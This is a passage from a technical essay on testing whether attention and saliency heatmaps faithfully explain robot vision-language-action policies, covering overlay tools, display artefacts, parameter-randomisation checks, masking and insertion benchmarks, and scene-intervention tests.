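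The SmolVLA code confirms the order of events. In the commit that added the policy to LeRobot, Capuano, Palma and colleagues, in *Add SmolVLA (#1175)*, pass each image through the vision encoder alone and append the instruction and joint readings later. In symbols, with $I$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction, $q$ for the joint readings and $\epsilon$ for the random noise from which the actions start, the overlay $M$ and the action chunk $A$ are

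$$M = m(I;\,\theta_v) \qquad A = D\big(E(I;\,\theta_v),\ \ell,\ q,\ \epsilon;\ \theta_a\big)$$

Here $E$ is the vision encoder with weights $\theta_v$, and $D$ is everything after it, with weights $\theta_a$. The formula for $M$ doesn't include $\ell$, $q$ or $\theta_a$. Changing the instruction to "pick up the blue cube" or replacing every weight in the action expert would therefore leave the overlay unchanged, even if the arm moved in a different direction. This conclusion comes from the order of the code, and neither project states it. The same reasoning applies to the pi-zero family, and to ACT with its joint positions and action decoder. The overlay still changes as the arm moves, but only because the arm changes the image.

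The problem is greater for SmolVLA because its default settings freeze the vision encoder. Shukor and colleagues trained only the action expert, and the chip designer Arm's tutorial *Fine-tune SmolVLA for an SO-101 pick-and-place task on an NVIDIA DGX Spark* also keeps the encoder frozen. Two robot arms trained from the same starting model, one relying on the cube and the other on the fixture, would then produce identical overlays for the same picture, so a developer couldn't use the display to tell them apart. ACT's activations can reflect the task because training adjusts its image network along with the rest of the model.

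The tool can still help with part of its stated purpose. If a cable or a patch of glare dominates the encoder's map, removing it and running the robot again takes a minute and may fix the fault. But visual grounding also includes matching the word "cube" to the right object, and these models do that after the stage the tool measures.

Attention captured later in the network can also be hard to interpret. Beegbrain (2025), in *Weekly Robotic June #3*, plotted the attention from SmolVLA's action expert to its inputs for a handful of demonstrations. The maps looked noisy and, unlike ACT's, did not concentrate strongly on the image tokens. Attention at this stage can vary with the instruction, though it is not an attribution either. A map from the vision encoder may look tidier simply because that part of the network comes before action selection.

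### From the grid back to the picture

Rollout gives a score for every pair of patches, but a heatmap can show only one score per patch. Combining the pair scores removes the information about which patch used which. In ACT, each cell's 512 numbers are reduced to a single strength, so two cells can look equally strong even if the later layers use only one of them.

The software then stretches the grid to the size of the camera image. For ACT, this spreads 300 scores over 307,200 pixels, or one score per 32 × 32 pixel square. Smooth interpolation between the squares creates the rounded blobs and their outlines, which seem to follow an object. A cube within a few pixels of the fixture may fall in the same square and share its score.

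SmolVLA's image preparation can also cause misplaced highlights. Its code shrinks the 640 × 480 picture to 512 × 384 and adds 128 blank rows at the top to make a square. If a display tool stretches the square map over the original picture without first cutting off those rows, highlights appear too low, by 120 pixels at the top of the picture, 60 in the middle and zero at the bottom. A highlight that belongs on an object near the top edge would appear on the empty table below it, so the policy would seem to ignore the object. Anyone adapting a tool to a new policy can catch this error by displaying a test map with one bright patch in a known place.

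### Two frames that look equally red

Before colouring the scores, software has to decide which score gets the strongest colour. A common choice is to divide each frame's scores by the highest score in that frame. In this invented example, the scores in frame B are one tenth of those in frame A:

| Region | Frame A, raw | Frame A, drawn | Frame B, raw | Frame B, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
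| Fixture | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Table | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

The two heatmaps are identical. On a fixed scale from 0 to 1, frame B would be almost uniformly dark, and the viewer could see that the scores had dropped sharply. Rescaling each camera separately also hides differences between cameras, because the wrist view and the overhead view each get a fully red spot even if the scores in one are much lower.

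Activation strengths, such as those the tool draws for ACT, can rise and fall together like this, but rollout scores can't because they sum to 1 in every frame. For rollout scores, the problem arises when the map is nearly flat. With 256 patches, the average score is about 0.0039. If the highest is 0.0040 and the lowest 0.0038, software that stretches this range across the full color scale will paint one patch fully red and another fully blue, although their scores differ by only 0.0002.

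*lerobot_attention_visualizer*'s project page describes red as high attention but gives no rescaling rule, so users can't tell whether redness is comparable between two frames without checking the code. Captum, a library of attribution methods, warns that pictures "may be misleading" when it divides by a number below 0.00001. This warning catches maps that are almost exactly zero, but Frame B, with a highest score of 0.08, would not trigger it.

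More elaborate rules have side effects too. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), a comparison of robot policies, describes its full procedure. It scales each map to sum to 1, subtracts the average map over 100 reference frames and keeps only the positive values. It then divides by the 99th percentile, caps the result at 1 and raises it to the power 0.6. Subtracting the average removes regions that are bright in every frame, such as the corners that some vision models regularly highlight, but it would also remove a fixture that the policy relied on in every frame.

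Raising the scores to a power makes faint regions brighter, so a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. This distorts the paper's difference maps, which subtract one policy's display values from another's and draw any gap below 0.25 in grey. If one policy scores 0 and the other 0.12, the gap becomes 0.28 and gets a colour. If they score 0.65 and 1, the gap becomes 0.23 and stays grey, though the original difference was almost three times as large. Readers can work this out only because the display method is public. For debugging, I would prefer a plain fixed scale with a legend, even if many frames then look dull.

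### Colour and blending

Colouring replaces a number with a shade that people can rank but not read precisely. It also hides what the number measures, because the same red can mean a large share of rollout attention for SmolVLA and strong activation for ACT.

*lerobot_attention_visualizer* blends the heatmap colours equally with the camera image, so the displayed colours depend on the scene as well as the scores. Suppose blue marks the lowest scores. In red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, a red cube at (200, 30, 30) blended with pure blue becomes (100, 15, 143), which is purple. A grey fixture at (128, 128, 128) with the same score becomes (64, 64, 192), which is blue. A viewer could easily think the cube had a higher score. Viewers can avoid this mistake by glancing at the separate heatmap stream.

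Some tools leave these choices to the user. *VLAExplain*, by the developer bjrobotnewbie, has controls for rescaling method, interpolation, colours and opacity, as well as for layer and attention head. These controls are good for exploration, but two people can use them to make quite different pictures from the same recording, so a screenshot should come with its settings.

### How old the overlay is

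The tool refreshes when the policy processes a new image, which for SmolVLA is about every 10 to 20 control steps. At 30 steps per second, which Shukor and colleagues use as a typical real-world rate, the overlay would change every 0.33 to 0.67 seconds. A gripper moving at 20 centimetres per second travels up to 13 centimetres in that time. If ACT executes 100 actions from each chunk at 50 steps per second, the overlay changes every 2 seconds. Between refreshes the tool logs nothing new, so the raw image in its viewer freezes along with the heatmap.

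The 10-to-20-step figure assumes real-time chunking, which *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) introduced to stop robots pausing between chunks. The network computes the next chunk while the robot executes the current one, and the method fixes in advance the actions that the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready. Black and colleagues tested it with delays of more than 300 milliseconds, during which a new image cannot affect the arm's movement. A developer who sees the gripper jerk during that delay would need to check the previous overlay, because the actions came from an earlier image.

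A smoother video does not necessarily solve the problem. *Physical AI Interpretability*, another open-source toolkit, draws the Transformer's attention for ACT, so its maps are closer to the action than maps of ResNet-18's activation strength. According to the documentation for a copy of the project, LeRobot's ACT runs only when its queue of actions is empty, so the maps arrive in jumps. The suggested workaround is to run the model at every step and discard the extra outputs. This makes the video smooth without changing the robot's behavior, apart from a possible small delay, but most frames show attention for actions that the robot never executed.

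Perturbation methods would connect the overlay to the action much more directly, but they are slow, which is largely why developers avoid them in live tools. ACT takes about 0.01 seconds per run on the graphics card that Zhao, Kumar and colleagues used. Hiding the 300 cells of a camera image one at a time, and running ACT again for each, would take about 3 seconds for one camera and 12 for the robot's four cameras. A robot running at 50 steps per second takes 600 steps in that time.

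Pi-zero is slower. Black and colleagues report that it takes 46 milliseconds to process the images and instruction on a fast consumer graphics card, before it starts refining its actions, while a control step lasts 20 milliseconds. At that rate, hiding 256 patches one at a time would take nearly 12 seconds per camera image for this stage alone. Running several masked images at once or hiding larger regions shortens the wait, but drawing attention weights still takes far less computation.

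Speed matters less with a recording. *lerobot_attention_visualizer* can replay a stored dataset without a robot, so a developer could spend minutes masking one important frame. But in a replay the policy's actions don't affect the next image, so the heatmaps show how the policy responds to images that resulted from someone else's actions.

### Inputs with no place on the image

The joint readings are the most obvious omission. ACT's Transformer receives 1,202 tokens when the robot has four cameras: 1,200 from the images, one for the joint positions and one for a "style variable" that stays at zero during use. Token counts do not measure influence, so the single joint token could still strongly affect the robot's actions. Suppose the demonstrators always started the arm from the same posture and closed the gripper at the same elbow angle. The policy could learn to time its grasp almost entirely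 from that angle. An overlay would still draw a heatmap on every camera image, but it could not show the influence of the elbow reading, which is not part of any image.

*src.attention_maps package*, the reference page for the ACT tool in *Physical AI Interpretability*, describes a partial remedy in which the tool, by default, draws a 15-pixel-wide border around the picture to represent the joint-position input. *Pi0.5 Attention Analysis*, a web demonstration of π0.5, shows heatmaps of 16 × 16 patches for each camera, with separate bar charts for the roughly 30 instruction tokens and 14 joint-state tokens. VLAExplain covers the same kinds of input, plus attention between the actions in a chunk, and needs about 420 megabytes of disk space for each run of the policy. All three displays use attention weights and inherit their weaknesses, but they at least show inputs that camera heatmaps leave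 out.

The influence of earlier images is harder to display. By default, SmolVLA receives only the current observation, but real-time chunking lets earlier images affect its actions. When this method computes a new chunk, it pulls the early actions towards those left over from the previous chunk, which was computed from an earlier image. An object that has since left the camera's view may therefore be part of the reason for a movement.

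ACT can depend on the past even more heavily. In the version that Zhao, Kumar and colleagues published, the policy runs at every step and the robot executes a weighted average of all the predictions made for that moment. The weights are

$$w_i = e^{-mi}$$

where $i = 0$ is the oldest prediction and $m$ controls how quickly the weights fall. If 100 predictions overlap and $m$ is zero, each contributes 1%. If $m$ is positive, the newest contributes less than 1%. A heatmap of the latest image would then concern less than a hundredth of the average that moves the arm, even if it were a perfect account of the latest prediction.

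A live display also doesn't show the policy's plans. A single map usually covers a whole chunk of actions and doesn't separate the next movement from one that comes a second later. In one frame from *Pi0.5 Attention Analysis*, the arm is carrying a can of soup and the heatmap highlights the basket. The caption concludes, "The model plans ahead." The heatmap does not establish that, because a policy that had learned only "when holding something, move towards the basket" would probably use the same pixels.

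A time series can at least show when attention moves. *OGAM* (2026), a monitoring method for robot policies, weights attention by its influence on the predicted action and adds up how much falls on each object. It plots the shares over time for the objects named in the task, their strongest competitor, the gripper and everything else. The graph makes it easy to see that the fixture's share rose just before a failed grasp, which a viewer might miss in a flickering overlay. The method needs an outline of every object. A simulator supplies exact outlines, but a real robot has to get them from another neural network. The method also produces measurements only when the policy runs.

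Earlier interactive debuggers were built around plots over time, with images added. *Vizarel* (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020) describes a prototype for reinforcement learning that links displays of states, actions and rewards, and lists saliency maps only as a future addition. For a pendulum, the prototype plots the angle and speed that the agent receives, next to a rendered image for the human. The same kind of graph would also show the joint readings that a camera overlay omits.

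*Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) describes a fuller version that lets a developer select past experiences, plot the error in the agent's value predictions along the whole episode, and hover over a spike to see the scene at that moment. The error plot wouldn't help with a cloned robot policy, which predicts no values. But the linked timeline would transfer easily, and a developer could use it to match each overlay to the image, joint readings and instruction that went into a chunk, and to the moment the robot began to execute it.

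## Testing a heatmap by altering the network or hiding parts of the input

A developer can test a heatmap without knowing what the policy depends on. One approach is to damage the network and check whether the heatmap changes. Another is to hide or reveal parts of the image and check whether the policy's behaviour changes. Researchers developed both approaches for image classifiers, and both need extra care when the network controls a machine.

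### Replacing the learned weights

A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so a heatmap meant to explain the network should change when random numbers replace them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into the parameter-randomisation check:

1. Compute the heatmap for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the output layer's weights with random ones and compute the heatmap again for the same image.
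3. Randomise the next layer back as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

They also randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained, which shows whether the heatmap depends on each layer. They compared heatmaps using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels, and two measures of shared edges and local structure.

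Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients, passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

With integrated gradients, the heatmap for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers were randomized. Anyone judging by eye would have thought the heatmap had passed the test, but the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. The outline remained because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the photograph shows through even when the gradients are meaningless.

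Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten zero.

The live overlay for SmolVLA must fail the check for every layer after the vision encoder, because the tool never uses those layers.

Passing a test that alters the network's weights is only weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful. A program that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator and then drew noise would pass, because any change to the weights would produce a completely different picture.

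A failure is more informative, but whether a method fails depends on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed. A photograph with one prominent object is a weaker test, since a good map and an edge detector may both highlight that object. For the robot arm, a developer should test with both the cube and the fixture in view.

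### The first benchmark for game agents

Huber and colleagues published what they believed to be the first benchmark of this kind for game-playing agents. They trained agents on Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and tested five heatmap methods on 1,000 states from each game:

- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a solid square over the screen and records how the chosen action's value changes.
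- Noise Sensitivity is their name for the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues.
- SARFA scores a region by its effect on the chosen action relative to the others.
- RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, hides many random combinations of regions and averages the results.
- LIME divides the screen into irregular patches, hides random combinations of them and fits a simple linear model to the agent's responses.

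Most of the methods depended clearly on the learned weights. Noise Sensitivity was the main exception. Its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer has the most direct influence on the action. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blurred circles with black ones made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of all the actions together, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. This result supports the complaint that a squared change over all actions measures a general disturbance.

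LIME also looked suspicious on the most edge-sensitive of the three similarity measures. Huber and colleagues think this was probably an artefact. LIME uses the same patch outlines for a given screen whatever the weights are, so its maps share edges even when the scores inside the patches differ.

### Hiding and revealing regions

In the masking test, software starts with the real image, hides the patches with the highest heatmap scores (the top 10%, for example), and runs the policy again. It then hides more patches and plots the result against the fraction hidden. The result might be the probability of the original action or, for a robot, the share of attempts that succeed. The insertion test starts with everything hidden and reveals the highest-ranked patches first.

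Petsiuk and colleagues summarised each curve by the area under it:

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 y(k)\,dk$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of the image that is hidden or revealed, and $y(k)$ is the measured result. A good heatmap makes the masking curve fall early, which gives a small area, and the insertion curve rise early, which gives a large one. (Some papers plot the loss of performance in the masking test, so that a larger area is better there too.)

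Hiding any tenth of an image might disrupt a policy, so the area means little without a control that repeats the test on randomly chosen regions of the same total size. A heatmap passes if hiding the regions it highlights has a clearly larger effect than hiding the random ones.

Masking tests whether the highlighted regions are necessary, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. The two hypothetical arms from the discussion of Shapley values show how a region can pass one test and fail the other.

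| Policy | Only the cube hidden | Only the cube revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Either object is enough | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Needs both objects | Fails | Fails |

A heatmap that ranks the cube first would score badly on masking and well on insertion for the first arm, and the reverse for the second, though both heatmaps may be correct that the cube matters.

A heatmap can pass both tests and still mislead. If the arm steers by the fixture and uses the cube only to time its grip, hiding the cube still makes the arm fail, so a heatmap that highlights the cube does well on the masking test. Moving the objects instead of hiding them would show that the arm steers by the fixture.

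Huber and colleagues used only the insertion test, because they thought masking was too similar to how their five methods compute heatmaps. They revealed 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, and scored the state value and the advantage separately. The separation is imperfect because, for the state value, they tracked the value of the originally chosen action, which combines state value and advantage. They ran every test twice, once with the hidden pixels black and once with them in random colours.

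No method did well on everything. With black pixels, Occlusion Sensitivity had the highest state-value scores on Pac-Man and Frostbite, and SARFA had the highest advantage scores on every game except Breakout, where a version of LIME scored highest. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected highlighted the score display at the edge of the screen, while the other methods' maps regularly did. This fits these results, since the points already won help to predict the state value but have little to do with the next move.

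With random colours, no method clearly beat a random heatmap at explaining the advantage on Frostbite or Space Invaders. SARFA's results on Pac-Man depended almost entirely on whether the heatmap and the test hid pixels in a similar way:

| Heatmap (advantage, Pac-Man) | Tested with black pixels | Tested with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA using black circles | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA using blur | 0.23 | 1.12 |
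| Random heatmap | 0.06 | −0.22 |

SARFA with black circles does worse than chance in the second column, although a developer who saw only the first row and first column would think it excellent.

### GRAF-VLA's results

Agrawal and colleagues ran masking and insertion tests on a robot policy in closed loop, so the robot carried out the actions it chose from the altered images. They used the Evo-1 policy on two simulated benchmarks. Meta-World has 50 tasks, such as turning a tap. LIBERO has 40 tasks and two cameras, one watching the scene and one on the robot's wrist. Each condition covered 10 attempts per task. Whenever the robot took a new image, the software computed a new heatmap and used it to choose which patches to hide or reveal. It altered the patches inside the vision encoder, after the network had converted each one to numbers but before it had combined them.

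Their baseline, AGVP, scores patches by the raw attention they receive from the action tokens. Its designers built it to discard unneeded patches rather than to explain actions, and Agrawal and colleagues adapted it in two versions, one using the early layers and one using all layers. These are the success rates on Meta-World, in per cent:

| Meta-World | Random patches | Attention, early layers | Attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
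|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% hidden | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Top 30% hidden | 49.2 | 17.0 | 30.6 | 6.6 |
| Top 50% hidden | 33.2 | 10.2 | 16.0 | 3.2 |
| Top 70% hidden | 13.8 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Top 90% hidden | 5.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Only top 10% revealed | 7.0 | 11.8 | 6.6 | 22.2 |
| Only top 30% revealed | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Only top 50% revealed | 29.6 | 41.4 | 24.8 | 56.6 |
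| Only top 70% revealed | 50.2 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 67.6 |
| Only top 90% revealed | 63.4 | 69.9 | 69.8 | 68.6 |

GRAF-VLA clearly did best on these tests. Hiding its top tenth of patches cut the robot's success rate to 18.8%, compared with 65.8% for random patches, and the robot succeeded in nearly half of its attempts with only the top 30% visible. Attention over all layers beat random patches on masking but not on insertion, at least with up to half the image visible. It apparently finds some patches that the policy needs, but not enough for the policy to act on.

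The LIBERO results are closer:

| LIBERO | Random patches | Attention, early layers | Attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% hidden | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| Top 30% hidden | 80.5 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 5.2 |
| Top 50% hidden | 52.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Top 70% hidden | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Top 90% hidden | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Only top 10% revealed | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
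| Only top 30% revealed | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
| Only top 50% revealed | 57.2 | 80.2 | 60.8 | 80.2 |
| Only top 70% revealed | 80.0 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 86.0 |
| Only top 90% revealed | 84.0 | 85.2 | 83.0 | 85.5 |

Early-layer attention did better than GRAF-VLA at small fractions, which matter most to someone looking at the brightest spots on a heatmap. Hiding its top 10% of patches cut success to 41.5%, compared with 59.5% for GRAF-VLA, and revealing its top 30% restored success to 56.0%, compared with 37.0%. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the policy may use the second camera to compensate for patches missing from the first, which would make the exact ranking less important.

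The random columns also give a rough idea of the noise. Hiding a random 10% of patches is the same as revealing a random 90%, so each random condition appears twice. The paired results differ by up to 3.6 points on Meta-World and 4.7 on LIBERO. GRAF-VLA's lead of about five points on LIBERO with 70% revealed is therefore weak evidence, but its deficits of 18 and 19 points at the small fractions are too large to dismiss as noise.

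### One prediction or a whole attempt

Agrawal and colleagues also measured how masking affects single predictions. The robot acted on the clean image, while the software separately computed the action chunk that the altered image would have produced. The score is the distance between the chunks from the two images. It should be large when the test hides important patches and small when it reveals them.

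On Meta-World, the attention baseline did better on this measure in seven of eight comparisons, covering four masking and four insertion fractions. Hiding the top 40% changed the chunk by 19.03 for the baseline and 18.05 for GRAF-VLA. GRAF-VLA did much better on closed-loop success, however. On LIBERO, the baseline again did better in seven of eight comparisons, by margins of a few per cent in total area.

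The two measures can disagree because a large change in the action need not make the attempt fail. If an arm can pass an obstacle on either side, masking a patch might switch it from one route to the other, producing a large distance even though the attempt still succeeds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their score, which assumes that the policy has one preferred action. Conversely, a small error in the gripper's position can ruin a grasp.

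Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, compared the two approaches on 30 LIBERO tasks with another policy, OpenVLA-OFT. They divided each attempt into phases and ranked the inputs in each phase, such as the wrist camera or the written instruction. One ranking used the immediate change in the action. The other, closed-loop ranking used Shapley values computed from whether the robot completed the task in repeated runs. They then replaced the top-ranked inputs and measured the loss of success as an area, with a larger area indicating a better ranking. The closed-loop ranking scored 0.810, the immediate-change ranking 0.670 and a random ranking 0.278. The gap supports closed-loop testing when the aim is to explain task success, but the closed-loop ranking had an advantage because it was computed from the same kind of outcome used to score it.

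GRAF-VLA had a similar advantage because Agrawal and colleagues tuned it on the same kind of closed-loop test, with 30% of patches on Meta-World and 50% on LIBERO, but left the baseline at its published settings. Tuning and final testing both covered all 50 Meta-World tasks and all 40 LIBERO tasks, although their supplement describes the tuning tasks as different from the final ones. The final test used new random seeds, which guards against a lucky choice of settings, but GRAF-VLA still benefited from having its settings fitted to these tasks and this type of test.

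Tuning could therefore explain part of GRAF-VLA's lead on Meta-World, and perhaps why the lead appears in closed-loop success but not in single predictions. It is unlikely to explain the very large gap between GRAF-VLA and random patches on both benchmarks. A fair comparison would tune the baseline just as thoroughly and hold back some tasks for the final test. Huber and colleagues came closer to treating methods equally, testing 4,918 combinations of settings across their methods and limiting each heatmap to three seconds of computation.

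### The bright corners

GRAF-VLA's highlighted corners can appear partway through a task. When the robot must put a bowl on a plate, the bottom-right corner is almost dark at first in both camera views and becomes bright after step 30, as the gripper nears the objects. This may be a faithful result that looks implausible, though most viewers would call it an error.

Agrawal and colleagues think the corner's token stores information about the whole scene. They base this on *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), which found that some image tokens in large vision Transformers have an unusually large norm (the length of the token's vector). These tokens tend to come from patches that resemble their neighbours. A classifier that received a single token from each image was much more accurate when that token was one of the unusual ones, which suggests that the network uses them to store information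 about the whole image.

The evidence that Evo-1 does this is thin. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the corners stay dark in a simple Meta-World scene with a single puck, where the network may need less extra storage. But they also report bright corners in a Meta-World scene with a tap, so the scene's simplicity cannot be the whole explanation.

If the corner patch's pixels are redundant, hiding them should have little effect on the policy. But hiding them would also have little effect if the heatmap were wrong, so this test alone can't distinguish the two explanations. A second test could do so by replacing the corner's token, after the vision encoder has finished, with its average over many other scenes and measuring how much the action changes.

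| Explanation of the bright corner | Hide the patch before the encoder | Replace its token after the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| The token stores scene information | Little change | Large change |
| The corner's own pixels matter | Large change | Large change |
| The heatmap is wrong | Little change | Little change |

The same replacement on random background tokens would serve as the control. Both runs should start from the same noise.

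Measuring the corner token's norm would be an easier first step. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) treats tokens with norms above the 98th percentile as unusual. This cutoff always labels 2% of tokens as unusual, so a developer should also check whether the corner token's norm is much larger than the other tokens' norms and grows when the highlight does.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the unusual tokens to a small set of neurons and, without retraining, gives the network extra tokens to hold the stored information. If the storage explanation is right, the same change to Evo-1 should remove the bright corner from the heatmap without changing the robot's behavior much.

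The masking test may also misjudge heatmaps that highlight the corner. Agrawal and colleagues hide patches before the encoder has stored anything in them. If the corner token does hold scene information, GRAF-VLA scores lower for ranking it highly, even though the policy depends on it. This could partly explain why GRAF-VLA trails at small fractions on LIBERO, but nobody has checked.

### Images the policy never saw

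The most common objection to masking is that the robot may fail because the masked image is unfamiliar, rather than because information is missing. Some agents in the Atari benchmark even assigned a higher value to a completely hidden screen than to the real one. Petsiuk and colleagues note that during insertion, a classifier may label an oval region revealed on a plain background as a balloon, so they reveal regions on a blurred copy of the image instead.

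The random-region control partly answers the objection. If the robot failed only because masked images look strange, hiding random patches would do as much damage as hiding the top-ranked ones. But the control is imperfect because highlighted patches tend to cluster, and a cluster can hide the whole cube, while scattered random patches of the same total area leave most of it visible.

*See like a Robot* (2026) includes a stricter control. Its policy receives the three-dimensional position of every visible point, and the experiment masked the robot and the target object in that input. One control moved the same mask to an irrelevant place, and another removed an equal number of scattered pixels. The success rate was 51.5% with the moved mask and 52.5% with the scattered pixels removed, both higher than with the robot and object masked. The shape of the masked area made almost no difference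 in this case. Heatmap testers could use the same method by masking the whole highlighted region, then moving that mask elsewhere.

Another reply is to retrain the network on masked images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, discuss a test called ROAR that does this, but it requires a lot of computation and cannot score an individual heatmap. It also replaces the original network with a new one, so it is little help to someone studying the policy already on the robot.

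*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours masking over insertion because masking begins at the real image and insertion begins far from it. It also found that sharply focused maps tend to do better on masking and spread-out maps on insertion. Results from masking small fractions of the image therefore deserve the most weight, and insertion can serve as a check that the heatmap hasn't missed other regions the policy needs.

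### Rankings that change with the type of masking

Tomsett and colleagues tested four heatmap methods and an edge detector on a classifier of small photographs, using 10,000 test images. The gradient multiplied by the input ranked first when they replaced the most relevant pixels with the average colour, but SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, ranked first when they used random colours.

Then they removed the least relevant pixels first, which should barely affect the classifier if the heatmap is good. The ranking reversed, and the edge detector, which ignores the network entirely, was among the best. It scored well because it gives low relevance to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information.

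The rankings also varied between images. Tomsett and colleagues used a statistic that equals 1 if the methods come in the same order for every image and 0 if the order is random. Its highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. So the method that ranks best on average may be a poor choice for the one frame in which a robot failed. These results concern one classifier, and Tomsett and colleagues present them to show what can go wrong rather than as a general law.

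Kim and Park found more stable rankings. They replaced inputs with an average, plain grey, blur or noise, and the rankings from any two replacement methods had correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. But they ranked only 12 to 24 large units per task, such as everything from the wrist camera during one phase, so their result doesn't show that rankings of several hundred small patches would be equally stable.

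A tester can address this problem by using at least two types of masking and reporting each result separately. An average over mask types, such as the one *VLA-Trace* reports, would hide a reversal like SARFA's on Pac-Man.

### Scores that include human labels

Some evaluations score a heatmap by how well it highlights the objects that people consider relevant. Petsiuk and colleagues explain that this cannot test faithfulness because, if a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a heatmap that correctly highlights the road scores lower for including an area outside the car's outline.

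The "overall score" that Yao and colleagues report for their navigation heatmaps does mix the two. They call it an F1-Score and define it as the harmonic mean of a masking score $D$ and a precision score $P$:

$$F = \frac{2DP}{D + P}$$

$D$ measures how much the log-probability of the robot's chosen action falls when the software masks the highlighted regions, minus the average fall for random masks. It is a reasonable measure of faithfulness, with the random masks as a control. $P$ measures how much of the highlighted area lies on labelled objects related to the instruction, so it measures plausibility.

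The mixture matters most on RxR, one of their two navigation benchmarks:

| RxR, in per cent | Masking score | Precision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 27.83 | 28.62 | 28.22 |
| Yao and colleagues | 28.46 | 42.41 | 34.06 |

The new method and Grad-CAM are almost tied on faithfulness, but their overall scores differ by nearly six points. If the new method had the same precision as Grad-CAM, its overall score would be 28.54 and its lead only 0.32. On the other benchmark, R2R, the new method leads substantially on the masking score itself, 31.98 to 17.66, so the claim that it is more faithful is much better supported there.

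Labels are easier to defend when the aim is to judge the policy. Zhang and colleagues labelled regions such as walls and reflections as irrelevant, then calculated what share of the highest-scoring patches fell on them. Across 41 simulated tasks, a higher share was associated with a lower success rate, with a correlation of −0.77 at the cutoff that gave the strongest result. But a high share in any one heatmap could mean either that the policy relies on those regions or that the heatmap is wrong, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which.

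## Testing what people infer from a heatmap by changing the scene

In Breakout, a heatmap may brighten around a gap in the bricks shortly before the ball flies into it, and a viewer may conclude that the agent is aiming at the tunnel. The map shows only that the network's output changed when software altered those pixels. The viewer is also assuming that the network recognises tunnels, would recognise one elsewhere in the wall, and moves the paddle to hit one. A masking test can confirm that the output depends on the bright pixels, but it does not test any of these assumptions.

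A scene intervention can test what people infer from a heatmap. The tester changes the environment's state, for example by moving the tunnel, lets the game draw the screen as usual, and watches what the agent does.

### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues surveyed how researchers used heatmaps of game-playing agents. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 11 used heatmaps as evidence for claims about an agent, making 46 claims in all. Researchers interpreted the bright areas as the agent's focus in every claim, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. They provided further experimental evidence for only three claims.

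Some of the claims are hard to test. One is that a diver in Seaquest was "misunderstood as an enemy", and it is unclear what observation could disprove this. Another is that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly passed enough cars.

The three tested claims needed only simple experiments. Researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned a triangle of enemy ships upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear them. Other researchers thought that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They watched more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation. All three claims held up, so people can draw correct conclusions from heatmaps. But according to the survey, readers could not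 tell which of the other 43 claims were correct.

### Writing a claim that can fail

Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for such claims:

$$\{X\}\text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned }\{R\}\text{, resulting in }\{B\}$$

$X$ is a set of things in the scene, $R$ is what the network has supposedly learned to represent, and $B$ is observable behaviour. For Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are salient ($X$), so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel ($R$) and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there ($B$). Nobody can see $R$ directly, but it implies what should happen when the tunnel is somewhere else.

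The next step is to choose a change to the scene. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concepts in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
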